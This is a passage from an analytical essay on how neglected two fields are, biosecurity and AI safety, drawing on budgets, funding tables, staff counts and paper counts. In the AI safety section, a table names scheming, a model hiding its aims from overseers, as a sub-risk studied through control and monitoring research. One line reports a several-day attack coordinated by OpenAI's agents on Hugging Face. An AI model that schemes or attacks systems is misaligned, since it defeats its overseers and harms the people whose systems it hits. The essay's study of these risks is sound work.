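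These are also categories of activity, and none corresponds to a sub-risk. The $5.9 billion for preparedness could go mostly to work on anthrax, influenza or an engineered virus, and the table would look the same.

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, came closer to the question by dividing an earlier budget into programmes that deal only with deliberate biological threats to civilians and programmes that also have other aims. Of the $6.69 billion requested for fiscal 2014, $835 million, or 12%, was solely for biodefence. (One sentence of the article has $853 million, apparently a misprint.) The largest items were $306 million for work with foreign laboratories on biological safety and disease surveillance, $250 million for BioShield, and $91 million for BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early.

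The 12% figure depends on the year chosen. In fiscal 2009 the share was 34%, because Congress put five years of BioShield money into a single budget. A year later it was 8%. Over the fourteen years that Sell and Watson covered, it was about 18%.

The 12% also does not show how much went towards preventing the worst pandemics. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so an anthrax vaccine can save many lives in an attack but cannot stop a pandemic. Sell and Watson count research on this vaccine as solely biodefence. They leave out programmes that deal only with pandemic influenza, although the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people. The share spent on preventing the worst pandemics could therefore have been more or less than 12%.

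### Does multi-purpose spending dilute a budget?

The other 88% of the 2014 budget was multi-purpose spending, such as helping hospitals handle a surge of patients, basic research on how infections cause disease, and military teams that respond to many kinds of disaster. This could mean that only an eighth of the biodefence budget was really for biodefence, or that most of the budget helped against both deliberate attacks and ordinary outbreaks, which would make it better value.

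Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, favours the second view. In remarks that Lewis quotes, he argues that a catastrophic pandemic would require the same hospitals, vaccine makers and public health departments as a smaller one. He doubts that a lasting profession devoted only to catastrophic biological risks will exist, and thinks specialists who cut themselves off from everyday epidemics would lose credibility with other scientists. 80,000 Hours adds that general protection can discourage an attack, since a state has less reason to build a weapon against people who are probably immune to it.

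The case for dilution is that ordinary defences may not work against the worst pandemics. Health services mostly notice a new disease when people fall ill, but 80,000 Hours reports that many experts worry about a pathogen that spreads without symptoms and does severe harm years later. Most drugs and vaccines work only against particular pathogens, and in theory someone could design a pathogen that escapes all of them. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a report for donors, quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt's view that vaccines would take months to make and distribute, if scientists could develop them at all. Inglesby himself accepts that some important work, such as the weapons treaty and rules for dangerous research, is not part of everyday public health.

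Both sides are right about some programmes, but the number of purposes a programme serves is a poor guide to how much it would help against the worst pandemics. Reusable rubber respirators, for example, would help against influenza and also against an engineered virus that no drug can treat. According to 80,000 Hours, they typically filter out 99% of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. The research group Blueprint Biosecurity estimates that enough of them for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. That is about 2% of the $130 billion that the world is said to spend on outbreaks. These multi-purpose respirators would do more against the worst pandemics than a single-purpose stockpile of anthrax vaccine.

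Lewis compares contributing to conventional biosecurity in general with "buying the index", as an investor does by buying a little of every share. He expects donors to do better by choosing the parts that matter most for catastrophes, and especially by steering existing programmes towards them. But he thinks the index could still be competitive if government interest makes money for conventional biosecurity much easier to get.

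### What earlier spending had bought by 2020

By Sell and Watson's count, the United States budgeted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2014 alone. If a large total were good evidence of coverage, the country should have been well prepared for a new respiratory virus when COVID-19 arrived.

Much of the money had bought products that would not have stopped a coronavirus. In 2003 an outbreak of SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, showed that a natural disease could be as dangerous as an attack. But according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, the BioShield Act, which Congress passed the following year, still directed billions of dollars towards countermeasures for suspected terrorist weapons such as smallpox, anthrax, botulinum toxin and nuclear radiation. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* lists what the government then bought for more than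 $2 billion: anthrax antitoxins and vaccines, treatments for botulism, a smallpox vaccine, and products for radiological, nuclear and chemical threats.

Fear of avian influenza in 2005 brought in hundreds of millions of dollars for influenza vaccines, including a reserve supply of the eggs used to make them. A 2006 law then created a federal agency to develop countermeasures for natural as well as deliberate threats. This wider mission was closer to what the country would need in 2020, but *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* notes that routine public health did not get stable funding to go with it.

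Some of the general capacity shrank. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the budget of the Hospital Preparedness Program fell consistently from 2003 to 2018, although the programme was the only federal source of money for preparing the healthcare system for emergencies. This decline was not visible in total spending. In Sell and Watson's figures, civilian biodefence funding grew by about 15% between fiscal 2006 and the 2014 request, while the hospital programme's budget fell by 46%. The rise in 2014 was mainly for a new laboratory for animal diseases.

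When COVID-19 arrived, masks and other equipment ran short and many people had to work without proper protection, so the budgets had left at least one important gap. The earlier spending may still have saved many lives, but nobody can observe the same pandemic without it to check. The virus engineering behind some of the vaccines came from a broad base of biological research, and the multi-purpose spending included research of this general kind. It is hard to say how much a biodefence budget contributed to the vaccines.

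COVID-19 was also mild compared with the pandemics that worry Lewis most. Countries recorded about seven million deaths, and many estimates are far higher, but even 20 million would be about a quarter of one percent of the world's population. The shortages during COVID-19 give reason to doubt that the same systems would cope with a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity.

### How billions became one billion

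Lewis tried to correct the totals for this problem by judging how much of the spending bears on the risk in question. This reduced billions of dollars of annual spending to about $1 billion of *quality-adjusted spending*. He calls the adjustment "guesstimated" and does not publish the weights. 80,000 Hours explains that most of the $1 billion comes from work that is not aimed specifically at global catastrophes but is still unusually useful against them.

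Lewis pictures biosecurity programmes as arrows. An arrow's length is the programme's funding, and its direction shows how well the work lines up with the goal of reducing catastrophic risks. If we take the picture literally, a $100 million programme at 60° to that goal contributes $50 million towards it, and one at a right angle contributes nothing.

Some biosecurity spending might even increase the risk of a catastrophe. The US National Institutes of Health funded experiments that made an avian influenza virus able to spread between ferrets, and later declared a moratorium on such work. The researcher who led the experiments defended them as useful for public health, and the virus spread much less easily than seasonal influenza. But if such research makes a catastrophe more likely, its budget should be subtracted from the spending total, and ordinary totals add it.

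To see how much the weights matter, we can apply some illustrative ones of our own to Lewis's US figures for 2019. He counted $3.2 billion for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, which leaves about $10.8 billion for the rest of health security.

| Weight on the $3.2bn | Weight on the $10.8bn | Quality-adjusted spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | $0.96bn |
| 20% | 3% | $0.96bn |
| 30% | 10% | $2.04bn |
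| 10% | 1% | $0.43bn |

Two quite different judgements give almost exactly $1 billion. The weight on the larger, less relevant pool is especially important, because raising it from zero to 10% doubles the result. It matters even more for global spending. If 1% of the $130 billion spent on outbreaks helps against the worst pandemics, quality-adjusted spending is $1.3 billion. At 0.1% it is $130 million, and at 5% it is $6.5 billion. Few people could say with confidence which of these three weights is best. But under logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth fifty times as much at the lowest weight as at the highest. That is a difference of 3.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, almost the four needed for a confident ranking.

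The weights also depend on values. Lewis is mainly concerned with events that could derail civilisation, and his rough threshold is the death of 10% of humanity. He therefore does not count antibiotic resistance as a global catastrophic risk, although in one worst-case model it kills 100 million people over 35 years. Someone who cares equally about every death would give work on antibiotic resistance a much higher weight and get a larger total.

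80,000 Hours gives a problem a lower solvability score when it leaves useful indirect work out of the spending figure. Quality-adjusted spending includes that work, so an analyst who uses it should not also lower the solvability score. Doing both would correct for the same work twice and make the problem look less promising than it is.

Analysts can sometimes estimate what the next investment would achieve without knowing total spending. Lewis cites a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health together would make pandemics 20% less likely and bring an annual return of 14% to 49%. A return that high suggests that the work is underfunded, whatever the world already spends. But the return depends heavily on the 20% figure. Lewis calculates that the programme would only break even if the reduction were 10%, and he expects the true reduction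 to be between 10% and 20%. The estimate also concerns pandemics that cost up to $3 trillion, so it provides little evidence about the return on preventing a far worse one.

### How likely are the worst pandemics?

80,000 Hours considers the best available forecasts to be those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experienced forecasters and experts on each subject to estimate the chances of extreme events. The ranges below run between the median answers of the two groups:

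- a biological event that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100: about 1% to 3%
- a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100: 4% to 10%
- human extinction from a biological event: 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100

The groups are fairly close on the first two and very far apart on the third. For a world of 8 billion people, a 1% to 3% chance of losing at least a tenth of them means an expected loss of at least 8 to 24 million lives. The extinction forecasts imply an expected loss of 160,000 lives at the low end and 80 million at the high end. At the low end, extinction adds little to the expected deaths of people alive today, whereas at the high end it accounts for most of them. (People who also count the loss of future generations will give extinction far more weight in both cases.)

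So the choice of a spending total matters more to some donors than to others. The two US totals for 2019, $3 billion and $17 billion, differ more than fivefold. That gap is larger than the threefold disagreement about the risk of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but much smaller than the 500-fold disagreement about extinction risk, so it matters much less to a donor who cares only about extinction. Lewis describes a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that shows how the disagreement about extinction risk affects cost estimates. They considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its present level. Counting the people who could live in the future, they found that each year of healthy life would cost between $0.13 and $1,600, depending mainly on the initial size of the risk.

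80,000 Hours cautions that there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately decades ahead. It also notes that the tournament's organisers chose experts who already worked on catastrophic risks, and that other biologists might give lower numbers. Individuals also disagreed much more than the group medians suggest. On one question about an engineered pathogen, answers within each group ran from about 1% to 25%.

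Forecasts of the relative likelihood of natural and engineered pandemics also depend on severity. In a 2008 survey that Lewis reports, the median respondent thought a natural pandemic was more likely than an engineered one to kill a million people by 2100 (60% against 30%). An engineered pandemic was thought more likely to kill a billion (10% against 5%) and 40 times as likely to cause extinction (2% against 0.05%). Lewis warns readers to give the survey little weight, but he agrees that human-made risks are greater at the highest severities. If he and the respondents are right, a budget could match the risk of ordinary pandemics and still give engineered ones a share ratio far above 1.

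Founders Pledge argues that this is roughly what has happened. It says the worst pandemics would be disproportionately harmful and are also disproportionately neglected, because catastrophic scenarios generally do not get priority for existing resources. In interviews in 2023, Inglesby described "COVID fatigue" in government, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a former White House adviser, said policymakers were tired of hearing about the pandemic and paying for it. Private funding had also fallen, because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed millions of dollars from the field. This is good evidence of the mood among funders but weaker evidence of how neglected the worst pandemics are, because the people interviewed mostly worked on the problem and Founders Pledge invites readers of the report to give to its own fund for catastrophic risks.

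Private funding in the field also depended unusually heavily on one donor. When Lewis wrote his profile, Open Philanthropy made most of the grants explicitly aimed at catastrophic biological risks. A small amount of funding from one donor can disappear if that donor changes strategy, and the spending total doesn't show this risk.

### Mirror bacteria

These budgets and forecasts can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, published a detailed warning about mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, as gloves do. Natural DNA is right-handed, and cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody can make one yet, but 80,000 Hours thinks it might become possible in less than a decade.

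The scientists argued that mirror bacteria might get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators. If they escaped and spread, they could cause mass extinctions. A few people had mentioned the danger before, but theirs was the first thorough technical study of it.

The earlier budgets had no category for mirror bacteria. Watson and Watson's breakdown by threat has a share for bioterrorism and one for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, but mirror bacteria would most likely come from a research project that nobody intended as a weapon. In the White House breakdown, the closest category is "threat awareness", which received 2% of the 2023 request. Nobody could have learned from a 2023 budget that mirror bacteria were neglected, because analysts had not yet listed them as something to fund.

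80,000 Hours names the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund as one of the main groups now working on the problem, but doesn't say how much the Fund spends. Dedicated spending would be an incomplete measure of preparedness anyway, because some general defences would also help. A respirator, for example, keeps out mirror bacteria as well as ordinary ones. But respirators would not protect crops or forests, and the scientists expected the damage to be extremely hard to limit after a release.

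The cheapest protection is not to make mirror bacteria at all. The group that issued the warning included many of the people who had been working towards them. If these researchers and their colleagues all stop, the risk will be largely covered at almost no cost, as it was with the sealed mineshaft. Unlike the seal, though, this protection would be fragile. Lewis points out that when each laboratory decides for itself whether to do dangerous research, the most optimistic one determines whether it gets done. A voluntary halt covers the risk only as long as every laboratory capable of the work takes part, and checking that they do would cost money.

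80,000 Hours counts the discovery of this danger among the biggest recent successes in biosecurity and credits it to "horizon scanning", the search for risks that nobody has recognised. The value of such searches is hard to estimate in advance. They can also backfire, because describing a new danger may help someone who wants to cause it.

### US budgets since 2025

The core public health budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is $9.23 billion for fiscal 2026, 0.2% less than the year before (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies, has $3.69 billion for fiscal 2026, according to its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026). The White House wants to cut ASPR's budget by $355 million, or nearly 10%, to $3.3 billion the following year, according to ASPR's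 *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*.

Reports about particular programmes are more worrying than the nearly flat CDC figure. The Trump administration began to cut or eliminate many biodefence programmes in early 2025, according to the insurance trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025). The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on research into biodefence and emerging diseases, and this money is in jeopardy according to an opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026). The article relays a report in *Nature* that officials had told staff to remove the word "biodefense" from the agency's website. A count based on labels could fall by about $2 billion with no loss of protection if the agency keeps funding the same research under another name. But if the agency drops the research and spends the money on other diseases, coverage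 would fall without any change in its total budget.

In July 2026, the government also published a five-year budget for medical countermeasures, prepared by the interagency group that plans for them (ASPR, 2026). The group estimates that $66.9 billion is needed for fiscal 2025 to 2029. It expects a shortfall of $33.5 billion, about half of the total, if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. The group didn't consider competing priorities, so its estimate is closer to a list of everything that would be useful than to a judgement about the best use of the next dollar.

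The unfunded half may not be spread evenly over the risks. ASPR reports that maintaining capabilities is the main driver of the projected need. Suppose that maintenance makes up two thirds of it, or $44.6 billion, and that officials pay for maintenance first. Flat funding of $33.4 billion would then cover three quarters of the maintenance and nothing new. Half the projected need would be funded, but a countermeasure for a newly recognised danger would get no money. Plans of this kind don't always make clear what would be funded first. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised a federal preparedness budget for lacking a cohesive plan of action.

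Some recent work starts from particular gaps. In autumn 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set up a working group to look for risks that the government could reduce quickly. CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* describes the group and its recommendations, which are ranked by priority. The 2026 federal budget also includes money to develop a Biothreat Radar Detection System. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on early detection, believes that with the right design the system could give reliable early warning throughout the country. SecureBio's own method reads all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater, so it can detect a previously unknown pathogen before anyone falls ill.

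## Money and staff for AI safety

AI safety is a younger and much smaller field than biosecurity, but its total spending is growing faster. Its largest funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as they gave in 2025. That doesn't mean people are doing three times as much work on the main dangers of AI.

### Three totals

The largest spending total people quote covers AI as a whole. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026), and some have since raised their plans. Much of this money pays for the data centres that train and run AI systems. Philanthropists expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in the same year, or about $1 for every $400 of that capital spending.

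Funding for a single problem is far smaller still. Researchers have found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to misbehave in general, which they call emergent misalignment. Known philanthropic funding for work on it in 2025 was more than $1 million.

The ratio of 400 to 1 is a poor measure of neglect. An airline also spends far more on aircraft than on inspecting them, and passengers can't judge from that ratio whether the inspections are good enough. Because more capable systems can do more harm, company spending on building AI affects the importance of the dangers in the three-factor formula, but it doesn't affect their neglectedness.

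The $1.8 billion can help a donor compare AI safety with another field, but a donor choosing between two problems within AI safety needs figures for each, which are harder to find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field, aimed to help funders see what others had already funded and how much they had spent, but says this "proves to be hard".

### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the field was still small enough that one could add up its funding funder by funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. Academic research added perhaps $11 million, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation. These figures cover research meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but not work on fairness, privacy, disinformation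 and jobs, which many people would also call AI safety.

AI companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so any estimate starts with a guess at the number of safety staff. A rough method is to multiply that number by a typical salary, then double the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture each had perhaps 5 to 40 safety researchers, which gives a combined total of about $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Doubling is a compromise, because total expenses were 1.6 times wages at one non-profit research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 3.3 times wages at another, Redwood Research. With the companies included, the field's total spending for 2023 was about $120 million.

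For 2025 and 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders. These are the seven largest:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from grants so far |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
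| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of a planned $20m to $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | Size of its first round |
| Total | $535m | $1,770m | |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the top three funders, and the figures for two of them are extrapolations. The table also leaves out companies and governments, so its totals cannot be compared with the $120 million for 2023. The two large philanthropic funders that year together gave $76 million.

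#### What one billion dollars includes

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its AI commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety, security and support for the field, but exclude biosecurity. On another page, however, Coefficient Giving expects to give around $1 billion in 2026 to AI and biosecurity together. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner, and more from other donors. The three $1 billion figures therefore cover different things. Biosecurity grants had already passed $150 million when Coefficient Giving published the first figure, so the combined total leaves at most about $850 million for AI.

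The bulletin's 2025 figure of $400 million is also uncertain. It comes from Coefficient Giving's public list of grants, but a comment on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* suggests that the list may have missed as much as half of that year's spending on global catastrophic risks.

These sums are also commitments, which can cover several years of work. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If grants are counted when they are committed, all $138 million falls in 2026, but spread evenly over the grant periods it comes to about $58 million a year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on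 alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A new organisation needs time to hire, so much of this money is counted in the total before anyone has done the work it pays for.

A single programme's grants can be far smaller than a funder's headline total, as with the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Beaty (2026) reported the Foundation's pledge in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The headline ties the whole sum to jobs, but Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says it covers several programmes, including medical research. He says his own programme, AI resilience, is finalising more than $130 million in grants.

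That programme has four parts: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety". OpenAI describes model safety as independent testing, industry standards and basic research on avoiding safety problems. If the four parts share the $130 million equally, model safety gets about $33 million. The bulletin counts $250 million from the Foundation as AI safety money for the year. Only about $63 million of that would go to model safety under an equal split, and the pandemic money could equally be counted as biosecurity spending.

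#### Commercial products

The total changes even more if it includes companies that sell safety and security products. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* puts investment in AI safety companies at about $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025. The company sells a report on this market, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are right, adding this investment would more than double the 2025 total, from $535 million to about $1.16 billion.

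Some commercial work clearly belongs in the field. Goodfire, for example, studies the internal workings of AI models, as several non-profit groups do. But start-ups also spend investors' money on sales, and their customers mainly want protection against losses of their own, such as those from a chatbot that leaks company data. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. If a tenth of the $626 million bears on catastrophic risks, counting that tenth adds $63 million to the 2025 total, an increase of only 12%.

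### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for three quarters of the table's 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together account for 90% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving relies heavily on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

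The funders also overlap. Tallinn and Moskovitz both support Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient Giving has given money to some of the smaller funders in the bulletin. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces grants to one research group from what it calls a diverse set of organisations. Three of the five main supporters it names are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A fourth is the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million. The pool's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

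The field has already lost one large donor. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, then closed in November when the FTX exchange went bankrupt. Many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. The OpenAI Foundation poses a different risk because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. A serious accident with an OpenAI system could reduce the value of that stake, leaving less money for safety just when people most wanted to spend it.

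When one funder is this large, its strategy also strongly influences which sub-risks get attention. Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient Giving now puts more effort into finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. It closed one of its open calls for proposals because it lacked the staff to do both. This may well produce better projects, but researchers worried about a danger that Coefficient Giving has not identified now have one fewer place to apply.

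### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

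Readers found both overcounting and undercounting in McAleese's staff figures. One, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant questions. Another argued that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations and missed many academics who do similar work under other names, and McAleese agreed. His list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

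Staff counts are most uncertain for AI companies. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated in its 2025 annual review of technical AI safety that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's outputs, during or after training, until the model behaves as its developers want. Adding all of these people would nearly double McAleese's technical total.

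It is debatable whether the 500 people working on iterative alignment should count as AI safety staff. Iterative alignment also makes products more useful, so companies would do much of it even if they weren't worried about catastrophes. Its value in preventing catastrophes depends on several assumptions that Arb Research lists, including that deceiving people will be hard for models without practice. Someone who rejects this assumption might give the 500 people hardly any weight, while someone who accepts it might think they do more for safety than the rest of the field.

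#### More money than staff

In a comment on Muehlhauser's essay, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's figures to about 1,400 people in May 2026. That would be 27% more than in September 2025, while the funders in the table expect to more than triple their giving. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours framework suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. By that measure, they would roughly double. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied to Abramovitch that 1,400 was probably too low, partly because McAleese had undercounted company staff. The growth rate could still be right if the counts for both years were too low by a similar proportion.

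The extra money can take a long time to reach anyone. Muehlhauser says that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. He thinks each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

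Muehlhauser was advertising for grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of them. The writer Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving, and that others could put more money to good use but not the best use, or are waiting for staff to review them. On either account, a large budget can leave useful work unfunded. A planned total includes money that has not yet been granted and so has not yet reduced any risk.

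### Staff for particular dangers

Arb Research sorts technical work into research agendas and estimates the staff for most of them, usually as a range. It spent only about two hours on each entry. Many of the agendas are methods, such as taking a model apart to find out how it computes its answers, which has 100 to 200 people. A method of this kind could help against several dangers, so its staff can't all go under one sub-risk. A few other agendas correspond more closely to a particular danger:

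| Sub-risk | Work counted | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model hides its aims from the people who oversee it (scheming) | Tests for scheming, lie detectors, monitoring of written reasoning, and control | 55 to 260 |
| A model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons | Tests for dangerous knowledge | 10 to 50 |
| AI systems cause harm by the way they interact | Theory and tools for aligning several AIs | 20 to 25 |
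| Bad values or institutions become permanent (lock-in) | One organisation in McAleese's list | 2 |

"Control" means getting useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. All of these figures are guesses. The scheming figure is the weakest because it is the sum of four ranges, and its high end is probably too high because the same researcher can be counted under more than one agenda.

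Even so, the table shows how strong a view of the weights a new researcher would need to choose between risks. Between 2 and 13 times as many people work on scheming as on harmful interactions between AI systems. If returns are logarithmic, the next researcher does more good on interactions unless scheming's weight is greater by at least the same factor. Someone who gives scheming five times the weight should choose scheming if about 55 people work on it and interactions if about 260 do. Better staff counts would settle that person's choice, but they wouldn't change the choice of someone who gives scheming fifty times the weight.

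The 10 to 50 people testing models for knowledge of weapons are only a small part of the defence against that danger. Arb Research leaves out most work on misuse, and biosecurity programmes such as stockpiling respirators would help against an engineered virus whether or not its maker had used AI. The figure for lock-in is also almost certainly too low, because McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 technical staff at Anthropic, for example, appear under interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Someone who studies lock-in at an organisation with a broader purpose would not appear under lock-in.

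Counts of money and staff for the same risk may also cover different work. Arb Research leaves AI rights out of its staff count, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* includes Longview, which runs a Digital Minds Fund, and Macroscopic, which supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Grants for this work can therefore raise the funding total without adding anyone to Arb Research's staff count. Dividing the funding total by the staff count would overestimate the money available per researcher.

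Work outside research is another large part of the field. Michael Dickens chose to study advocacy for AI policy instead of technical research, mainly because he thinks advocacy is much more neglected. McAleese's figures support him on staffing, since the organisations McAleese classes as advocacy have 79 staff, about an eighth of the technical total. Dickens also had a personal reason for his choice, because people with more expertise than him already look for neglected research ideas. The two kinds of work may also have different returns. One successful campaign for a law could change what every company does, while a second campaign for the same law might add little.

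### Company teams and AI agents

Much of what AI companies do for safety doesn't appear in these counts, because both McAleese and Arb Research rely on public information. Companies can also change their priorities quickly without hiring anyone. In August 2026, after a series of incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 existing engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is almost four times the technical safety staff McAleese lists for the whole company. Arb Research's review doesn't cover security, so the move might not change its staff figures.

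Engineers moved after an incident work on a problem that has already occurred. Moving them is sensible, but like much of the US biodefence spending after the anthrax letters, it may do little against other kinds of danger. Lock-in, for example, may come without early warning.

Head counts are also becoming less informative because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do some safety research. Muehlhauser reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over all AI research and development in the next year or two. Even if agents do only half the work of a ten-person team, the team can produce as much as twenty people did before. If they do nine tenths, it can produce as much as a hundred, but McAleese's method would count ten people in both cases.

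Spending totals reflect some of this change because they include the cost of running the agents. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. But people still have to check the results, especially when the agents resemble the systems whose safety is in question. Coefficient Giving mentions a several-day attack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety team would not want to rely on unchecked research by agents that might behave this way.

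Automation is also likely to help work on some sub-risks more than others. An agent can run thousands of experiments on lie detectors if a computer can score each one. Arguments about which institutions would prevent lock-in are much harder to score, so people may have to do more of that work themselves. Two sub-risks with twenty researchers each could then receive very different amounts of useful work, and one with five researchers and a large computing budget could receive more than either.

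## AI safety papers by topic

Estimates of how many people work on a particular danger are mostly guesses. Papers are easier to count, because they are public and anyone can tell a paper's topic from its abstract. Researchers publish far more on AI safety than they did a few years ago, but few of their papers are on the topics that specialists rank highest.

### How fast is publishing growing?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language technology for words related to safety. They found about 600 papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, so output more than tripled. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied most of the same conferences and a few others, but found at most 126 safety papers in 2022 and 1,282 in 2025, which is at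 least a tenfold increase. (The 126 is the total for 2021 and 2022 together.)

Chalkidis and Søgaard define AI safety broadly, including hate speech, unfair treatment, sexual content, false information, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. They did not check the thousands of matching papers by hand, and they offer the results as a guide to trends, not as precise numbers. Silva and Oduro count only research on understanding highly capable systems, aligning them, or protecting them against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They class discrimination and privacy as AI ethics, and ordinary reliability as a separate category.

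Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. A model first classed each paper by its main focus as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. In a second pass, a model dropped candidate safety papers that treated safety only as a side note and gave each of the rest one main topic. This left 2,182 safety papers. On a sample, a model from another developer made the same second-pass choice about 85% of the time. One author reviewed 34 cases in which the two models disagreed and agreed with the original model in 29.

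The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Silva and Oduro compared their results with another recent classification, which uses a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Their dataset contained 1,882 of the papers that study classed as safety, but their model classed only 27% of them as safety.

The conferences have also grown. The papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard found rose only from about 9% to about 12% of all accepted papers. At a constant 9%, there would have been about 1,600 of them in 2025, so roughly two thirds of the increase came from conferences accepting more papers. Research that fits Silva and Oduro's narrower definition grew much faster than the conferences, from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or 1,282 papers. At a constant share, there would have been about 100. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

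### Shares and counts

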